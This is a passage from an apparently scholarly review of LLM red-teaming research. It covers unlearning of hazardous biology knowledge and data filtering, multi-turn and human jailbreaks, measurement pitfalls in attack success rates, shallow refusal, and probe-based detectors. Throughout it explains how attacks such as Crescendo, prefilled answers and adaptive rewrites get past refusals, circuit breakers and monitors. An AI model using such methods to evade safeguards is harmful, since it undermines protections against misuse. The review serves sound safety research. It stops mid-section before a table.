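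The accuracy of the model's valid answers also suggests that some knowledge survived. The RMU model gave a valid answer, one of the four letters, only 40% of the time, but about 40% of those answers were correct, well above chance. Jang and colleagues counted each invalid answer as a random guess worth 25%, which brings the overall score to about 30%. As they note, the higher accuracy of the valid answers could mean that RMU mainly disrupts the output. It could also mean that the model stays coherent on the questions that RMU affected least. The second explanation is somewhat favored by their check on the output probabilities, in which scoring the letter the model rated most likely gave results close to those from its written answers.

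### Automated conversations in 2026

In August 2026, Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods against attacks that included Crescendo, the automated multi-turn attack that the 2024 experiment did not use. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B. NPO and SimNPO train a model away from unwanted answers, and OrthoGrad restricts the unlearning updates so that they interfere less with other knowledge.

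| Method | WMDP-Bio, asked directly | After the strongest attack | After Crescendo | MMLU | Harmless nearby biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | – | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 53.8% | 38% |

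Models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO look equally safe when asked directly. Under the strongest attack, a version of GCG that needs access to the weights, the SimNPO model recovers most of its original score and the RMU model gains three points. Crescendo recovers nothing from any of the five unlearned models. It succeeded once on another model, raising the score of Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%.

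The automated conversation got nothing from RMU, where people had recovered half the answers, but the two tests measured different things. Diamant and colleagues placed the attack text in front of a multiple-choice question and recorded which letter the model chose. Quite different methods repeatedly scored 24.7% or 24.8%, as one would expect if the models picked the same letter every time. Such a model would fail the test even if it still had the knowledge. A person would notice the problem and try another approach.

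The two RMU models also differed. Diamant and colleagues' version lost a third of its MMLU score, while Li, Han and colleagues reported that theirs kept its general abilities. A likely reason is the setting α, which was 5 in Diamant and colleagues' model and 5,000 in Li, Han and colleagues'. If α plays the same role in both, Diamant and colleagues' model had far weaker protection for ordinary text, and some of its resistance to attack may come from damage to its general abilities.

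Damage to the model's general abilities does not fully explain RMU's resistance to attack. On Zephyr-7B, for which Diamant and colleagues used the weights published by RMU's developers, the MMLU score fell by only about one point, yet the strongest attack raised the WMDP-Bio score only from 31.7% to 36.4%. RMU seems to resist automated attacks better than competing unlearning methods. Whether it also resists human attackers better is unknown, because Li, Han and colleagues tested no other unlearning method.

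The last column of the table shows what legitimate users lose. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, write 100 safe questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. Llama-3-8B answered all of them correctly before unlearning and 26% after RMU, about what guessing would give. No biologist checked the questions, and a perfect score from a small model suggests that they are easier than the expert level the researchers aimed for. If so, the collapse is worse, because the model lost even easy biology. Using Wikipedia as the retain set does very little to protect harmless biology. Li, Pan and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem in 2024, when CUT removed introductory virology along with the hazardous material.

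Newer methods try to make the changes more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes methods like RMU for disturbing internal states without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge, and proposes disturbing only chosen features. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) objects that nobody can tell from RMU's weight changes what the model has lost. It instead uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal states into many separate features, and holds selected features at set values. More selective methods could reduce the harm to ordinary biology knowledge, but it would still be unclear whether a patient person could recover the hazardous knowledge.

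### Relearning after fine-tuning

Further training can show more clearly than a conversation whether a model's knowledge is hidden or missing. If a model regains its biology knowledge after training on text that contains no biology, that knowledge must still have been in the model.

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used circuit breakers to suppress models' biology knowledge and found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data also reversed unlearning, and a study that restored removed abilities by editing a model's internal states.

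Relearning from hazardous text is harder to interpret, because the model might be learning the material for the first time. But a suppressed model that recovers within a few hundred training steps is probably regaining old knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that earlier studies consistently undid existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer, while its own models, which had never seen most of the biology, still scored low after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous text.

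These results come from other methods and other models, but they support the interpretation that the red-teamers drew on knowledge still in the unlearned model. They matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Chat users cannot retrain a model that runs on a company's servers, so the human conversations are the more relevant test for those models.

### Filtering the training data

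If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could instead keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. Li, Pan and colleagues questioned this approach in 2024 because users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* answers that objection with experiments on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. A classifier, trained partly on expert-labeled examples, was then used to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document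 flagged by the word search, or 8.42% of the main training set.

The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general ability. Picking the longest answer is enough to score 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the researchers tested biology knowledge on two subsets that make such shortcuts harder. The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options. When they saw all four options, they scored above chance, and circuit breakers suppressed the answers slightly more than filtering did.

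The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tampered with the models. Training on Wikipedia text, which had undone the circuit breakers, left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. These results strongly support the idea that missing knowledge is harder to recover than suppressed knowledge, and they largely answer the objection of Li, Pan and colleagues, at least for models of this size. However, attacks on the filtered models' internal states worked surprisingly well, raising their scores on the multiple-choice questions, though not when the models rated each answer separately.

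Filtering does not stop a model from using what someone tells it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a research paper, and then gave the models each question with the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers did not. The two defenses therefore cover different weaknesses, and models with both resisted the attacks best overall. None of the combinations withstood an attack in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

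The same finding is relevant to the 22 recovered answers because it shows that a model can correctly answer questions about biology it never learned if the conversation supplies enough of it. This also limits the danger, because an attacker who already has the right passage gains less from the model. *Deep Ignorance* makes this point about search tools and adds that companies could give trusted scientists a model connected to a database of sensitive biology and give everyone else the same model without the database.

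The researchers expected training on deliberately false biology to protect a model better than filtering alone, but it brought no convincing improvement. It often raised the model's scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because the false texts still taught the model to recognize the right kind of answer.

Several AI companies have said that they filter hazardous material from their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they measured the effect. Its evidence comes from fairly weak models. The researchers trained the unfiltered version only until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, well below the 69.1% that Diamant and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Because their tests used single questions, the researchers also skipped the training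 that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. The study therefore includes no multi-turn testing like the 240 hours that people spent talking to the RMU model.

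## Separating human skill from the number of turns and attempts

The human attackers in the 2024 experiment at Scale AI and UC Berkeley could send many messages, learn from each answer and try again. Any of these advantages, as well as their skill, could have produced part of their lead. Later studies vary these factors more or less separately, and their results suggest that extra tries and feedback from the model matter a lot, while spreading a request over several messages matters fairly little in itself.

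### The same text in one message or several

To measure the effect of the number of messages, a study has to keep the wording the same. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, did this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They wrote each harmful request in a simple code and sent the same text either as one message or split across several. They decided the splits in advance, so nobody adapted a message to the model's replies. They labeled the answers by hand and dropped the ambiguous ones.

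The single message succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided version 24.1%. Gibbs and colleagues labeled results for 382 prompts in total, and a three-point gap in a sample of that size could easily be chance.

The averages are similar, but the two formats often succeeded on different prompts. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only when divided, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message. This is probably because weaker models have more trouble following a coded request that arrives in pieces. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the divided ones, compared with 93.5% and 87.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Among requests that the models understood, 28.7% of the single messages and 36.1% of the divided ones succeeded.

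These differences rest on small numbers. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus would fit as few as 12 successful prompts, with five working only when divided, one only when whole, and six both ways. Each prompt also ran only once in each format. A model's answers vary from run to run, so two identical runs of a prompt with an even chance of success would give different outcomes half the time. Gibbs and colleagues accept that luck may explain some of the disagreement between formats, but doubt that it explains all of it, because for several models one format clearly succeeded more often than the other. Running each prompt twice in the same format would have shown how much of the disagreement was luck.

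They also tested filters that use a language model to read the messages. One of these, NeMo Guardrails running on GPT-4, blocked every divided attack but missed 51.8% of the single-message versions. This is weak evidence that dividing an attack makes it easier to catch, because the same filter also flagged 96.1% of completely harmless conversations written in the same code. An attack counted as blocked if the filter flagged any one of its messages, so longer conversations had more chances to be flagged. A simpler filter that the researchers built on GPT-4 also blocked every divided attack. It flagged only 2.1% of the completely harmless conversations, but 35.7% of harmless requests that contained alarming words.

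Stanford AIMS Lab's page *MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks)* has the same name as Scale AI's collection of human conversations, but it describes the eight models and coded requests from the dataset by Gibbs and colleagues. The page also treats a label of 2 as a full jailbreak, whereas Gibbs and colleagues used 2 for ambiguous answers. If the lab averaged the original labels, its ranking of the models counts ambiguous answers as the worst failures.

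### Human conversations condensed into one message

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the successful conversations in the MHJ dataset and combined the human messages from each into a single message, using three fixed layouts. They compared these single messages with the original sequences on four models. An answer counted as harmful if an automated grader scored it at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

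| Model | Original conversation | One message, average of three layouts | One message, best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline claim, that condensed messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points, comes from the last column, where each condensed attack had three tries and each conversation had one. With one try each, the condensed messages did better on two models and worse on the other two. Condensing also tended to make the answers less harmful. The share of answers with the highest harmfulness score fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and layout. On GPT-4o mini, it fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, depending on the layout.

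The same problem affects the result for Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta. It let through 66.1% of the original conversations and between 56.6% and 58.5% of the condensed messages, depending on the layout. The condensed messages did better than the originals, at 71.0%, only when a conversation counted as a success if any of its three layouts got through.

So most of these attacks did not depend on sending the messages one at a time, although the red-teamers may have needed to work that way to find them. They had worked out what to write by trying messages on hardened models and changing course when an approach failed, and the dataset keeps only their successes. A condensed message contains the result of that work. The original conversations involved no adaptation in this test either, because Ha and colleagues replayed messages that people had written for other models. Much of what the red-teamers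 had found evidently worked on models they had never interacted with.

### How extra tries raise the success rate

Suppose that one try at a request succeeds with probability p, and that each try is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one success is about 67%. That chance is 36% with two attempts and 89% with ten. The increase comes only from the extra attempts, since the chance of success on each one stays the same.

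The average success rate alone does not show how much extra tries will help. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 20% per try. If every request has a 20% chance, five tries will succeed on about 67 of them. If half have a 40% chance and the rest have none, five tries will succeed on about 46. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, extra tries add nothing. Assuming that every request has the average chance therefore gives an upper limit when only the average is known, and researchers have to measure the effect of repeated tries directly.

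Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the same plain requests to Llama 2 chat models many times. Raising the randomness of the answers left the average success rate of a single try at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But it gave more requests at least a small chance of success, so more of them succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

In another of their tests, repeating each of 160 requests 50 times without a jailbreak succeeded at least once for 83% of them. An earlier study of the same model reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, which also used about 50 tries per request, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a new attack that gets many tries should at least outperform repeating the plain request.

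Studies of multi-turn attacks often don't compare them with the same number of single-message attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. If each single-message try independently had a 35% chance of success, five tries would succeed on about 88% of requests, so the extra tries alone could account for the whole gain. In practice, five tries would probably succeed less often because some requests are harder than others, but a fair test would have given the single-message attack five tries.

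*David vs. Goliath* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It trained one model to talk another into forbidden actions. The peak success rate during training was 73.1% with a single message and a larger text allowance, and 77.4% with up to three turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that multi-turn conversations exposed more weaknesses than single messages when both had one attempt at the same harmful goals. However, a separate program wrote the single messages, so the conversations may have done better partly because their prompts were better written.

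### Automated conversations under equal limits

Automated multi-turn attacks also differ in how many tries they get. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 159 requests from HarmBench. It first ran each attack as its developers had configured it, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. It then limited all five to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts.

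They also scored each attack in two ways, with the judge that came with it and with a stricter test that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the results on Llama-3-8B, the model family that the 2024 experiment's hardened models came from.

| Attack | Own judge, full budget | Own judge, ten exchanges | Three judges, full budget | Three judges, ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
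| FITD | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| CoA | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| XTeaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

FITD drops from first place to fourth, almost entirely because the other judges rejected most of its successes. ActorBreaker's success rate halves when it can no longer restart with a new approach. Crescendo, which looked second-weakest under the original conditions, becomes the strongest attack.

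Zhang and colleagues next tested which parts of Crescendo made it work. They replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another attack. The components were the part that writes the messages, the part that revises a failed message, and the control policy, which decides whether to continue, retry, start over or stop. Changing the part that writes the messages made by far the largest difference, while changing either of the others had a moderate effect.

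This result offers some evidence that feedback helps. Crescendo and XTeaming write each message after seeing the model's previous answers, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Under the strictest conditions, Crescendo and XTeaming took the top two places on all four models tested. But the attacks differ in other ways, and those that plan ahead can still revise a message after a failure, so feedback may explain only part of the result.

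The researchers also compared running one attack strategy repeatedly, with random variation, against working through a list of different strategies. Both eventually reached similar success rates, but the single strategy needed fewer runs. A program can therefore explore many different conversations without a person or even a list of strategies. When Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message writing with XTeaming's revision and control policy, the new attack outperformed both original attacks on 19 of 21 models.

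In 2024, people succeeded on more than half of the requests against every hardened version of Llama-3-8B, while Crescendo succeeded on 45.9% against an ordinary version. These results don't establish that people still do better than Crescendo, because the requests, judges and limits all differed.

### Why success rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that what a success rate measures depends on four choices: the requests, the definition of success, the conditions of the attack, and how several tries are combined into one result. Two rates are comparable only if these choices match. In one study they examined, a new attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31% on the same model. The new attack's score counted the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG's counted a single answer. With 392 answers, even a request with a 1% chance of success per answer would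 succeed 98% of the time.

Judges make mistakes, and these do not always cancel out. If T is the share of truly harmful answers that a judge catches, F is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and α is the true success rate, then the expected measured rate for a single try is

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Suppose that attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two models, and that the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each model correctly. On the first model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks 14 percentage points safer, although the two are equally safe.

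Turn limits and stopping rules make this problem worse. If the judge checks every answer and the attack stops at the first apparent success, each turn adds another chance of a judging error. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that gives ten harmless answers in a row would count as broken about 40% of the time. Longer conversations would then look more dangerous even if they weren't.

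The choice of requests also matters. In one test set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a question about using adult dating apps was labeled harmful. They found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activity had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and avoided comparing numbers across papers when the test procedures measured different things. They also did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the judge or number of tries was unclear. By the same rule, comparing the 24.1% that Gibbs and colleagues reported with the 86% in *AutoAdv* does not establish which attack is stronger. Comparisons within one study are safer if both sides had the same budget and judge.

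### People against adaptive programs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares people directly with stronger programs that adapt to each defense. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, used these programs to attack 12 published defenses and also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The competition tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to make the system act against its user. The participants as a group succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and an automated search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The group also needed fewer queries overall than the search.

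Much of the group's lead may come from its size. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, and one success among them counted as a success for the group, while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect additional runs to help the search considerably, because its results varied a lot from one run to the next. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, since people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

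The size of the crowd also explains how a defense can stop nearly every attack and still fail. In one challenge, only 0.4% of submissions got past the MELON defense on a Google Gemini model. At that rate, 500 independent submissions would produce at least one success 87% of the time.

The team's result on circuit breakers is more relevant to the 2024 experiment. A program that learned by trial and error had a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests against this defense, which earlier automated attacks had seldom broken. It had advantages that a person in a chat window lacks, including a score based partly on the model's output probabilities. It also ran 32 sessions of five tries for each request and was given the original paper's description of the defense.

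In each session, the program saw the model's response to one prompt before proposing the next, so it could learn from the answers without building up a conversation. This suggests that feedback between separate attempts can partly replace feedback within a conversation. The low automated scores in 2024 seem to have resulted more from the programs' limits than from any barrier that only a person could get past.

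### What is left for human skill

Crowd size cannot explain much of the human lead in 2024, because at most three people tried each request. Success with so few people and so little time still suggests skill, but probably less than the original gap implied, since a multi-turn program would have shared some of the human advantages. None of these studies tested people and multi-turn programs on the same hardened models, with the same requests and number of model replies, so the size of the remaining human advantage is unknown.

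Human skill also goes into automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense and checked the successes by hand. These checks matter because a program optimizes whatever its scoring rule rewards, and a person can usually tell when the result is worthless. In one test, their program learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defense.

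These studies contain little about biology. *MT-JailBench* and the circuit breaker test both used HarmBench, but neither reports a separate rate for the benchmark's chemical and biological requests. Ha and colleagues used the public version of MHJ, which lacks many of the biology conversations. Gibbs and colleagues used a general list of harmful goals, and the competition involved tasks such as sending emails. None of the studies tested whether a model's answers about hazardous biology were correct.

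People may have a larger advantage in biology than in these tests. An automated attack needs a judge to measure its progress, and HarmBench's automated grader was inadequate for the technical biology in the 2024 unlearning test. With an unreliable judge, a program could make thousands of attempts to refine a wrong answer. Someone with the right training could notice the error and ask a better question.

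## What happens inside a model as a conversation escalates

Refusal depth can mean whether a model can still refuse after writing the first words of a harmful reply, whether it still refuses after a series of harmless-looking exchanges, or whether it has any dangerous knowledge left to reveal once refusal fails. A safeguard can be deep in one sense and shallow in another, which helps explain how a defense can stop nearly all single-message attacks and still fail against a person who builds up context over several messages.

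### Refusal along an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, an open model from Google, with the base models they were trained from. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed at each point. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

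They then started the raw models' answers with the opening words of a refusal. Raw Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests without these words, and to 2.1% with the most effective opening. For raw Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A few words can therefore make a model with no safety training look almost as safe as one that has had it, so safety training can produce good scores by making those words likely.

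The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows why this is fragile:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the answer's first token. Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability drops to 0.0008, and the model looks safe. But if an attacker gets the model past the first token, the rest of the answer still has a probability of 0.8.

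Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods cause this. People who write example answers don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. When a model instead learns from scores on its own answers, it soon opens with a refusal nearly every time, so it rarely gets a low score for continuing a harmful answer.

The chat version of Llama 2 gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. They then trained the model further to refuse 256 harmful requests, half the time placing the start of a harmful answer before the refusal. This cut the two rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. It also lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated attack, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

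*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training the model in stages. This training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The model also better resisted attempts to supply the opening of its answer.

In another test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates can hardly have taught the model all the subjects of those answers, so it must have had most of the ability already. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of the model's answers, the rate after the full attack was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limit, which protects the model's refusals but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge.

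DERTA trains a model to refuse at any point in an answer, yet human red-teamers still bypassed its refusals on most requests. This is likely because the model learned to interrupt answers to openly harmful requests, whereas a person can arrange a conversation so that the final request and its answer both look ordinary and nothing triggers a refusal.

A model may also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal states at these tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone. The states at the answer's own tokens distinguished them much less clearly. This suggests that a model can often detect that an answer is plainly harmful while writing it. It is less clear whether it can also do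 so after a long conversation that looks harmless.

### Refusal along a conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft examined this using Crescendo, an automated form of gradual escalation. They planned 20 attacks for each of ten harmful objectives against two models, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the version with RR circuit breakers. Each attack could take up to ten turns and back up and try again up to ten times. Both models refused or broke down when asked for the same things directly.

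An automated judge scored 64.2% of the attacks on the ordinary model as successful, and 54.2% of those on the circuit breaker model. Zou and colleagues had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks the model had not trained on. The two studies used different requests and judges, but comparing the defense's effect within each study shows a similar gap. Circuit breakers removed about nine-tenths of the successful attacks in Zou and colleagues' tests, but only about a sixth in this study.

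Attack success rates for individual objectives are imprecise. With circuit breakers, they ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. Each objective was meant to have twenty trials, which can only produce multiples of 5%, so many of these rates must come from fewer. For an objective concerning a dangerous pathogen, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the ordinary model and 62.5% on the hardened one, a smaller difference than one trial would make. The researchers wrote the success criteria without expert advice, so these rates measure willingness to answer and are weak evidence of whether the biology was right.

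The automated judge's verdicts did not always match the researchers' view of what counted as a success. For the close study, they therefore carried out five non-biology attacks on the circuit breaker model by hand and checked that each met their criteria.

They then trained probes, here small neural networks, to tell harmful text from harmless text. The training data came from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one answer, that Zou and colleagues had used to build circuit breakers. For each token of an answer, the probe was trained to predict which set the token came from, using the model's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers. On held-out tokens, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the circuit breaker model. The researchers appear to have split the data by token, so parts of the same answer could be in both the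 training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

The main experiment kept the final harmful answer fixed, word for word, and changed only how much of the conversation came before it. With k for the number of exchanges included, the model read:

- k = 1: the last request and the final answer
- k = 2: the last two exchanges
- k = n: the whole conversation

At each length, the researchers counted how many tokens of the final answer the probe classified as harmful. The count generally fell as k rose. In four of the five conversations, it fell most sharply between no earlier exchanges and one. When the model had the whole conversation, its internal states for the final answer were closer to those for harmless text than for harmful text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the probe classified many more of the answer's tokens as harmful.

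Circuit breakers depend on these internal states, so they can miss a harmful answer whose state looks harmless. At least for attacks that build up context, the five conversations are evidence against Zou and colleagues' assumption that the state behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack.

### Context or turns

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether the division into turns matters apart from the content by putting the entire conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into one user message. The probe readings hardly changed, and the attacks generally still worked. The model's internal states therefore depended mainly on the text that came before the answer, and very little on whether that text arrived in turns or who had written it. This fits the finding that human conversations condensed into one message often still succeed. The single-message version is not a practical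 attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's earlier answers.

The researchers also blocked the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier answers. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the final answer as harmful, so the earlier answers had helped make the request look harmless. In others, the change was much smaller, probably because the user's messages were enough to set the context.

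These results support an explanation in which each request looks harmless given what came before, the model complies, and its answer becomes part of the context for the next request. But the probes were trained only on single exchanges. A long history may move internal states away from the training examples for reasons unrelated to harm, such as length or a change of subject. Putting everything in one message does not rule this out, because that message is just as long as the conversation. A better control would put a long, harmless and unrelated conversation before the same harmful answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be detecting some other difference between the training examples and the conversations.

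The study also shows only a correlation. To show that the harmless-looking state causes compliance, researchers would have to change that state directly and see whether the model refuses again. The study covers five conversations, one kind of attack and one family of 8-billion-parameter models, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

*GRAF* (2025) found that, across all of HarmBench, a model's internal representations of harmful requests moved slightly closer to those of harmless ones as the conversation history grew. Context also changes models when nobody is attacking them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models performed worse over several turns and changed their stances under persuasion. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes a more systematic test that gives a model four different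 views of the same conversation at every turn and compares the resulting internal states.

### Detecting an attack across several messages

If a model's internal states still contain some sign of an attack, a separate detector, called a probe, could find it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), one of several recent works on this approach, notes in its review of the field that probes can often detect misuse earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

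Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector called GradSafe, which was designed for single messages. GradSafe calculates how the model's weights would change if it were trained to comply with a message. Unsafe requests tend to push a small set of weights in a similar direction, so the detector compares each message's push, g(x), with a reference direction taken from known unsafe requests:

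score = cos(g(x), g_unsafe)

To apply this to a conversation, the researchers scored each run of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They tested this method on the 537 human conversations in the MHJ dataset and on harmless conversations from two sources. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

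With three messages at a time, the AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, but only 0.76 against 2,000 conversations between real users and chatbots. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Real users bring up sensitive subjects, role-play and write oddly. Some of the supposedly harmless conversations also contained jailbreak attempts, which the researchers kept because real traffic contains them.

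On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector performed worse when it scored all the user messages together (AUC 0.74) than when it scored single messages (AUC 0.81). The researchers think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few harmful ones. Even with single messages, a cutoff that flagged 10% of harmless conversations caught only 51% of the human attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms for every attack it caught.

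GradSafe detected automated escalation less well than human attacks. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations that Sheta and colleagues collected, its AUC was 0.50 with single messages, which is no better than chance. With three messages it was 0.31, meaning that successful attacks usually scored as safer than ordinary conversations. GradSafe uses only the user's messages, and in these attacks the harmful content mostly appears in the model's answers. The human attacks, many of which the red-teamers had labeled as direct requests, showed more signs of harm in the user's messages. So an attack that is better at breaking models is not necessarily harder to detect.

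On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC never rose above 0.59 and scoring the whole history worked best, so the dilution explanation does not seem to hold for every model. Using a reference direction based on multi-turn attacks did not help on Llama, although that trial used only 20 attacks.

A probe that is highly accurate on ordinary examples can also fail when an attacker adapts. One probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had rewritten. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes, which were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate, could fail in the same way.

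Newer detectors read the model's internal state at different points in the conversation. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which deals with privacy, tracks how far that state moves between turns, so it can detect a gradual drift even when every message looks harmless. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reads the state during the first few tokens of the model's answer, after an attacker has supplied the opening words but before the harmful part appears.

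*D-Judge* (2026) instead interferes with the attacker's feedback. It rewrites the model's answers so that they keep their meaning but mislead the automated judge that guides a multi-turn attack. Rewriting only the first answer substantially reduced the attack's success rate. This method probably protects much less against people, who can judge for themselves whether they are getting closer to their goal.

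### Training on whole conversations

A more direct remedy is to train models on multi-turn attacks. *X-Boundary* (2025) extended the circuit breaker approach by training on conversations produced by an automated attack. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared X-Boundary with five other earlier defenses and a new one, training all of them on the same conversations.

The method has the model write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. During training, each conversation is labelled harmful or harmless, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its final decision matches the label and 0 otherwise. In a second version, a separate model judges the reply, and the defended model can also choose to steer the user towards something safe. Both versions reward only the last turn, where the attacker makes the real request.

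The table shows some of their results, converted from rates of safe answers to ASRs. The automated attacks were the same kinds as those in the training data, but with new requests. The human attacks came from MHJ. The last column for each model gives the share of 340 harmless questions that the model refused.

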